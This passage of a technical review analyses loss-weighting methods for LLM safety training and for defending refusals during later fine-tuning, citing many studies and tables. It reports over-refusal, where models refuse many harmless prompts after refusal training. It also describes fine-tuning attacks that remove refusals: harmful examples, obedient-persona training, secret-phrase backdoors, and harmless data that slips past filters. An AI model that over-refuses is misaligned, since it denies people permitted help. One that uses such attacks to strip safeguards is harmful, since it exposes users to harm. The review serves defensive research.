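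To check where the weights were highest, the team had GPT-4o, which was not shown the weights, label the parts of 1,000 replies that contribute to a safety judgement or refusal. The average weight in those parts was 1.6 to 1.7 times that in the rest. This is a moderate difference, and the loss would already emphasize those parts somewhat without the weights, because the divergence between the two copies also grows where they disagree.

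This study's ablation is more direct than W-DOOR's. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, for models trained on replies the student generated.

| Model | Before training | Trained without weights | Trained with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
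| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The team also tested a second set of requests and a version trained on replies that the teacher wrote. The weights lowered the rate in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The effect is likely real because it is so consistent, but it is again small compared with the effect of training without weights, which accounts for 87% to 97% of the full improvement in the table.

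Qin and colleagues count incoherent or irrelevant replies as successful attacks, which makes the Qwen results harder to interpret. After training with the weights, Qwen-3-8B gave such replies to 61% of the Swahili requests and unsafe ones to only 7%. The incoherent Swahili replies alone add about six points to its ten-language average of 10.0%, so a one-point improvement could come from better Swahili. The Llama results are clearer because those models gave very few incoherent replies.

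Adaptive weighting doesn't always help. When the team substituted two other adaptive objectives on Qwen-3-8B, the MultiJail rates were 12.2% and 10.9%, compared with 11.1% with no weights. The dual-perspective weights also depend on a reliable teacher, since they strengthen the teacher's confident predictions even when those are wrong.

### Penalising what the base model prefers

The training method in the November 2025 paper on incomplete learning applies weights to candidate tokens instead of target tokens. At each position in a harmful answer, Bach and colleagues find the 100 vocabulary tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the aligned model. They then add a penalty proportional to

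$$\alpha \sum_{v \in M} z_v^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of 100 tokens, $z_v$ is a token's logit in the model being trained, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The idea is to make the base model's preferences less influential wherever safety training left them in place.

The formula does this only roughly. It penalises the square of each selected token's logit, which pulls the logit towards zero and so raises any that start below zero. The penalty's strength, $\alpha$, is meant to adapt to the number of tokens the base model favours, but the formula divides that number by the vocabulary size. With the 45 or so tokens that the team counted at early positions and a vocabulary of about 128,000, $\alpha$ would rise by less than 0.1%.

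The rest of the loss trains the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. According to the paper, the imitation uses maths problems and the penalty uses harmful answers from HEx-PHI. The penalty therefore seems the more likely source of the safety gains. But the published comparisons always use the two parts together, so they can't show how much the penalty contributes, or whether choosing the tokens this way is better than penalising other tokens.

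On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method cut the success rate of forced openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples. The test had 384 requests, so the two methods differ by about one reply.

### How much each example counts

Weights can also differ between examples. Multiplying an example's loss or repeating the example in the data gives it more influence, and so can the choice of averaging method. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, sometimes unintentionally. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed a model to write its own refusals to about 40,000 harmful prompts and kept only replies that a classifier confirmed were refusals. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts (19.9%) had no usable refusal. These are the requests that the model was least likely to refuse, so dropping them removes some of the most useful examples. Up to four rounds of retries, with increasingly firm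 instructions, reduced the number to 79.

#### Training on refusals alone

At the extreme, refusals get all the weight. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) include a baseline that trains only on refusals in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They fine-tuned six chat models on about 700 requests from one category at a time, each paired with a stock refusal, using response-only loss. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the models refused 93% to 100% of the target requests but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, not borderline cases like those in XSTest.

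The table shows the results for Gemma-3-4B, which refused 0.4% of harmless prompts before training. The last two columns come from a method that trains one copy of the model to refuse the target requests and another to comply with them, then adds the difference between the copies' parameters to the original model. Both columns show results at the lowest tested strength at which the model refused at least 98.5% of the target requests.

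| Category | Target refused before | Target refused, refusals only | Harmless refused, refusals only | Target refused, difference method | Harmless refused, difference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 64.6% | 99.6% | 18.6% | 98.6% | 23.8% |
| Crime | 34.8% | 99.8% | 57.0% | 99.2% | 42.0% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 99.6% | 68.6% | 99.0% | 32.2% |
| Health advice | 4.6% | 99.4% | 83.4% | 99.0% | 89.2% |
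| Legal advice | 1.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 99.4% | 95.6% |

The less the model refused a category before training, the more harmless requests it refused afterwards. The logit gradient may explain this. When the model already refuses, the error on the refusal's opening tokens is small, so training changes the model little. Training has to change the model much more when it usually complies, and nothing in the data prevents that change from spreading to every request.

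Kasliwal and colleagues blame the lack of an opposing training signal or a limit on which parameters can change. The last columns suggest that how far training pushes the model also matters. The difference method includes a signal to comply, but it still refused many harmless requests when its strength was high enough to refuse almost every target request. At a lower strength, it refused 83.6% of the crime requests and only 2.2% of harmless prompts. The refusal-only baseline has no strength setting, and the comparison includes only its result after four passes through the data. Stopping sooner might have given a better balance.

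#### Why refusals spread

Adding ordinary examples helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look toxic.

To explain this, the researchers studied how a training step on one prompt affects the first reply token for another. If $x$ is a toxic prompt paired with a refusal, and $x'$ is another prompt, then a small step changes the refusal's probability roughly as

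$$\Delta p(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x).$$

$K$ measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are, so it is high when the parameter changes that affect one prompt's logits also affect the other's. $K$ was high between toxic and toxic-looking prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout training. Giving refusals more weight therefore pushes the model harder towards refusing both kinds of prompt, and can't by itself teach it to tell them apart.

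Lu and colleagues propose an extra stage before safety training that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. A trainer can also add toxic-looking prompts with helpful answers to teach the model to treat the two kinds differently. The measurements used only 25 prompts of each kind. They also covered only the first reply token, so they may miss differences that emerge later in a reply.

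#### A different loss for harmless examples

Trainers can also give harmful and harmless examples different losses. López-Ávila and colleagues do this to teach Qwen3-8B a narrow rule: refuse requests for political manipulation, but keep answering other political questions. Harmful examples get ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal. Harmless examples get a KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p_0$ with those of the model in training. Its gradient for the logit of token $v$ is

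$$p_\theta(v) - p_0(v).$$

This has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, but the original model's full set of probabilities replaces the single correct token. The gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and grows only if refusal training changes how the model answers harmless requests. Cross-entropy on replies sampled from the original model has the same gradient on average, but with more noise. Qi and colleagues did something close to this when they mixed the original chat model's replies to ordinary instructions into their recovery training.

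The KL penalty can protect only the kinds of request included in the data. When the researchers trained on political refusals alone, refusals of the target requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and the average rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%, so the apparent transfer to other kinds of harm may mostly be a general tendency to refuse.

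The source of the harmless replies also matters. In a separate comparison, replacing externally written replies with the model's own verified replies lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. This is probably because the penalty applies along the text of the reply, so if the model would rarely write such text, the penalty protects predictions in contexts it rarely reaches. Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers, so whether it refuses may be determined well after its first token, in reasoning that external replies don't match.

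The researchers then added pairs of prompts on the same topic, one to refuse and one to answer, and tested the model on 1,539 pairs from a different source. False refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% (443 fewer prompts), while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7% (64 fewer). These comparisons change the training data but not which loss applies to which kind of example, so they don't show whether the KL penalty works better than cross-entropy on the same harmless examples.

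## Protecting refusals when a model is fine-tuned again

People often fine-tune an aligned model again to teach it a new task or adapt it to a company's data. Some providers offer this as a service. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider runs the training. The replies in those conversations become the targets, so the model learns to produce them even when they conflict with its earlier safety training. But the provider still chooses the loss and can use it to protect refusals.

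### How later training removes refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, using 64 examples per training step, and tracked how quickly its refusals broke down. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradient were largest on the opening tokens. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the tuned model's own replies, was also largest there.

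Six steps are only three or four passes over the data. This speed makes sense if refusals are shallow, because training then mainly has to replace the opening of the response.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Ten steps of training on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1%, and ten steps on a dataset of database queries raised it to 13.6%. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%.

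Qi and colleagues suggest that the aligned model has learned to begin ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples start directly with the summary or the query. The first target token therefore has a low probability and a large gradient. Training the model to drop its stock opening for ordinary requests might also disrupt the one it uses to refuse harmful requests. When the opening tokens supply most of the gradient, they largely determine the direction of the change, even though AdamW rescales each step.

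The damage varies between models. The same harmless datasets, and a third dataset of maths problems, left Google's Gemma 1.1 7B at 2.0% to 2.9%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found little change when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 5,000 news-classification examples. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 7.0% to 8.0%. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, it rose to 95.0%.

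### Limiting how far the opening can move

To protect the opening, Qi and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that weakens as the model moves away from its original predictions. Let $y_t$ be the target token and $c_t$ everything before it. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities is

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t),$$

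where $p_{\text{aligned}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\bigr),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The derivative of $\log(1+e^z)$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$. Only the second term of $\Delta_t$ depends on the parameters being trained, which gives

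$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)\;\nabla_\theta\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\bigr].$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a token weight. The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models agree and $\Delta_t$ is 0. As the target becomes more likely, $\Delta_t$ turns negative and the weight shrinks. The table gives the researchers' settings and the weight once the target's log-probability has risen by 2.

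| Position in the reply | $\beta_t$ | Weight at the start | Weight after a rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Second to fifth tokens | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |

A rise of 2 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 7.4. If the original model assigned a harmful second token a probability of 0.0001, training on that token almost stops by the time its probability reaches 0.0007. A token that starts at 0.5 can only double in probability, so its weight never falls below 0.4 even at $\beta_t = 2$. The constraint is therefore strictest on openings to which the original model assigned low probability, including both harmful openings and harmless ones that a new task requires.

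The constraint kept the attack success rate at 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also made two other fine-tuning attacks less successful. One trains the model to adopt a completely obedient persona, and the constraint cut its success rate from 79.5% to 8.1%. The other trains the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears, and its success rate fell from 90.9% to 10.9%.

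These results also depend on a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten steps. The constraint has no effect on the first step, when every weight is 1, so a full-sized step could do damage before the weights have shrunk. The table shows the effects of the constraint and the warm-up separately for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each column comes from a different fine-tuning dataset, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

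| Fine-tuning method | Attack success after harmful examples | Attack success after Samsum | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 88.9% | 23.4% | 41.7% |
| Ordinary loss, with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Constrained loss, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 37.2% |
| Constrained loss, with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 37.4% |
| $\beta_t = 0.1$ at every position | 86.2% | 3.9% | 39.4% |
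| $\beta_t = 2$ at every position | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

On Samsum, the warm-up accounted for nearly all the improvement. Ordinary training with warm-up did almost as well as the full method, while the constraint without warm-up did not help. This supports the idea that large early steps cause the damage from harmless data, and it suggests that warm-up is an easy precaution. Against the harmful examples, however, warm-up alone did not help, and the constraint was necessary.

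The last two rows show why the strength has to vary by position. A weak constraint at every position failed to stop the harmful examples, while a strong one stopped them but left the model with 2.1% accuracy on maths, far below the 25.5% it had before any fine-tuning. Even the recommended settings lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4.3 points on Llama, though they didn't lower it on Gemma.

Earlier safety training also affects the outcome. Qi and colleagues took their model that had already been trained on recovery examples and fine-tuned it again with the ordinary loss and no warm-up. The attack success rate was 55.2% after fine-tuning on the harmful data, but only 2.1% after fine-tuning on Samsum.

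### The cost to the new task

A trainer could go further and mask the opening of each reply completely. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* describes a test in which the first five tokens of every reply carried no loss. The model was safer on HEx-PHI than after standard fine-tuning, but its answers to ordinary instructions were worse. The researchers point out that early tokens often carry information the model needs for its new task.

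Later studies differed widely on how much the softer constraint reduced accuracy. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tested it on a mixture of maths problems, harmful examples and refusals in the ratio 9:1:1. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested it on maths data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The table compares GSM8K accuracy after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning.

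| Model | Study | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qi and colleagues | 41.7% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Qi and colleagues | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 81.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Wang, Shi and colleagues | 46.4% | 43.7% |
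| Llama-3.2-1B | *Shape it Up!* | 35.0% | 8.0% |

The last two rows use the same model, but the constraint lowered its score by 2.7 points in one study and 27 in the other. The difference must come from the data, the training settings or the test, so protecting the opening does not lower scores by a fixed amount. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.6% before the maths training, so the constraint removed the entire gain from that training.

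Protection was also weaker than in the original experiments. With 10% harmful examples in the maths data, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Shape it Up!*, Llama-3.2-1B trained only on harmful data replied safely to 35.8% of HEx-PHI requests with the constraint and 4.9% without it. That study gives $\beta_t$ for the first token as 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the runs used that value, the first token was less protected than Qi and colleagues intended, but this wouldn't explain the loss of maths ability.

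### Protecting particular tokens

A constraint based on position applies equally to the first word of a maths solution and the first word of a harmful answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues instead choose tokens by identity. They have an aligned model reply to harmful requests, then calculate how much more probability it gives each vocabulary token than its base model does, averaged over all positions. The 50 tokens with the largest differences are the "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

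During fine-tuning, the method, called PACT, adds a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions among these 50 tokens, giving more weight to tokens that had larger differences. The penalty applies throughout the reply. On Qwen2.5-7B with the same maths data, PACT lowered the HarmBench attack success rate to 29.5% while keeping accuracy at 80.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell to zero.

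Choosing the right tokens accounts for only part of PACT's effect. In a test on news data, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the input to the frozen reference model. On a harmful training example, that input is normally the request and the answer so far. A shallowly aligned model given this input is likely to continue the answer, so matching its predictions preserves little safety. PACT therefore mixes in the reference model's predictions when it is given the reply without the user's request.

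The penalty also controls less than its description suggests. The formula rescales the reference's probabilities so that the safety tokens' probabilities add up to 1. If the tuned model's probabilities are rescaled too, the penalty constrains the odds between "cannot" and "I", for example, but not the total probability of the 50 tokens. An agreeable opening outside the set could then become much more likely without directly increasing the penalty.

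*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) proposes a similar method that keeps the logits of a predefined set of safety tokens close to their original values. Keeping a token's logit constant doesn't keep its probability constant either, because the softmax probability also depends on every other logit. If training raises the logit of "Sure" and leaves that of "cannot" unchanged, "cannot" still becomes less likely. Both methods must therefore rely partly on shared parameters to limit changes in the logits of the other tokens.

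### Weighting text by its safety

The loss can also depend on whether the training text is harmful. In *Shape it Up!*, a guardrail model, which is a classifier that judges whether text is safe, reads each reply in the customer's data a few tokens at a time. Let $s_t$ be the probability it gives that the reply is safe up to the end of the current piece. The loss for each token is

$$\ell_t = s_t\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\bigr] + (1-s_t)\,\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}\bigr),$$

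with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The model imitates safe passages as usual. In unsafe ones, the loss instead holds its predictions near those of the original model, whereas a mask would simply ignore them.

When a guardrail was used to weight parts of each reply, Llama-3.2-1B trained only on harmful data replied safely to 72.1% of HEx-PHI requests, close to the original model's 75.5%. Using the same guardrail to discard whole examples gave 56.4%. With the mostly harmless 9:1:1 mixture, the advantage nearly disappeared: weighting gave 86.1% and discarding gave 83.3%, with about the same maths accuracy. Weighting therefore helped most when the training data contained a lot of harmful text.

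The weighted loss also reduced the harm from the guardrail's mistakes. The researchers altered the harmful answers to mislead the guardrail, which raised the share it missed from 3% to 34%. After training on the examples that got through, the model replied safely to only 14.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 82.9% when it was trained with the weighted loss. The weighted loss helped because the guardrail checked each answer in pieces and still flagged most of it as harmful.

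The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee, but it is weaker than it looks. By the theorem, the tuned model's harmfulness can exceed the original's by at most the guardrail's error rate plus a term that grows with the KL divergence between the two models. The divergence term alone bounds the increase for any fine-tuned model, whatever loss it was trained with. The guarantee is therefore useful only if training keeps the divergence small.

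*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* uses a stricter version of the same idea, with weights of 0 or 1. It scores each token by its log-probability under a model trained on harmful answers minus its log-probability under a model trained on useful ones, then masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset. For Llama-3-8B, a judge preferred the HEx-PHI replies of the model trained this way to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 87.5% of the time. Masking a random 10% of tokens gave 65.0%, so part of the gain for this model may have come from training on less data or from chance. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, random masking made no difference, while masking the highest-scoring tokens gave 69.9%.

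Ranking tokens across the whole dataset worked better than masking a tenth of every reply, because harmful answers contain far more tokens worth removing than harmless ones, such as recipes. But the high-scoring tokens weren't all near the start of a reply, and some came from harmless examples.

### Harmless answers to requests the model would refuse

A filter that looks for harmful content can miss data that teaches a model to stop refusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, reported that training on harmless answers weakens refusals much more when the answers follow harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. They scored replies to AdvBench requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After 300 steps of training on ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13. Training on harmless answers to harmless prompts it often refused gave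 an average of 2.82, though a safety classifier flagged none of those examples. Training on openly harmful data gave 4.64.

The researchers then compared four sets of 100 examples with identical answers but different versions of the prompts. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. After training, the average harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Since the answers were the same, the increase must come from the prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, but the scores rise in the same order as the refusal rates.

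The logit gradient may explain this. If the model is about to refuse but the training example gives a helpful answer, the first word of that answer has a large prediction error, and training lowers the probability of the refusal opening. The same parameter changes tend to affect requests that look alike, as Lu and colleagues found in the opposite case, where refusals spread to harmless prompts. The model can then learn to refuse less in general, including when a request really is harmful.

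The effect was specific to requests that might call for a refusal. On 200 ordinary instructions, the tuned model refused 3.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% before training. The apparent size of the damage also depends on the measure. In the strongest version of a related test, 94% of replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47, so many of those replies evidently gave little or no harmful help.

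This makes over-refusal harder to correct, because the usual remedy is to train on helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. The borderline examples that Yuan and colleagues added reduced over-refusal but made attacks somewhat more successful. Pairing these examples with refusals of truly harmful requests can teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of request instead of refusing less everywhere.

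A provider could also judge examples by their effect on the model. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a training step on each example would lower the logit of "I" relative to that of "Sure" at the start of the reply to a harmful request. To a first approximation, this is the dot product of the gradient for the training example and the gradient for that difference in logits. The provider first fine-tunes on all the data, and filters out the worst examples only if the model then fails a safety test. In experiments that mixed task data with harmful data, the method kept the attack success rate below 6%.

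Because GradShield measures influence instead of content, it could in principle catch harmless answers that weaken refusals. But it discards whole examples, including their useful parts, and its score depends only on the first token.

### Whether guarding the opening is enough

*Shape it Up!* reports that fine-tuning can leave the opening of a refusal intact and still stop the model from refusing. A constraint on the first five tokens offers little protection against this.

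Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured how often an initial preference for refusing failed to produce a refusal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, on harmful code examples, then gave it 110 harmful requests and recorded the probability it assigned to refusal openings. This probability was between 0.6 and 0.9 for 68 requests, and 52 of those replies still ended in harmful text. It was above 0.9 for another 32 requests, and 22 of those replies also did. Fine-tuning also left information about whether requests were harmful in the models' internal representations. In three models that complied with nearly all harmful requests after fine-tuning, simple classifiers could still use these representations to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

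Their defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the customer's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

Both terms use eight harmful requests that the provider chooses in advance. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$ is a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the first reply token close to the original model's. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy on the same complete two-sentence refusal for all eight requests. Every training step includes these requests along with one of the customer's examples. Since each cross-entropy term is an average, the refusal counts as much as the customer's reply, however long that reply is.

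The researchers trained five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for harmful code. The table gives the average attack success rate for different versions of the defence. A judge model scored replies from 1 to 5 and a score of 3 counted as a success, so these rates aren't comparable with rates that count only a 5 as a success.

| Terms added to the customer's loss | Attack success rate |
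|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| KL penalty on the first token | 71.9% |
| KL penalty and loss on the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Loss on the full refusal | 43.3% |
| KL penalty and loss on the full refusal | 23.1% |

Protecting only the first token left most attacks working, and making the KL penalty stronger didn't reliably help. Adding loss on the first refusal token could even make the model more vulnerable, and on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it raised the average from 28.5% to 79.2%, possibly because the refusal starts with "I", which can also begin an offer to help.

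Extending the loss to the rest of the refusal made the largest difference. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues, but the customer's data were breaking that tendency, and training on the later tokens helped correct this. However, SafeHold's refusals contain no harmful text, so its loss doesn't directly train the model to recover if someone forces a harmful opening.

Some of SafeHold's benefit comes from new safety training, not just from preserving the original models' behaviour, since those models had an average attack success rate of 52.0% before any fine-tuning. The rate fell from 36.3% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on the harmful data to 23.1% after 600, because every step also repeated the refusals.

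Other results in the study are reasons for caution. The undefended models complied with 95.1% of the harmful requests, yet reportedly refused 59.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with only 2.7% for the defended models. The undefended models' two figures are hard to reconcile. SafeHold also worked best at exactly the default weight on the refusal loss in all five models. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the attack success rate was 34.8% at that weight, but 69.7% at half of it and 59.2% at double. The ablations used one random seed, so a provider couldn't safely assume that the same weight would work for another model or dataset.
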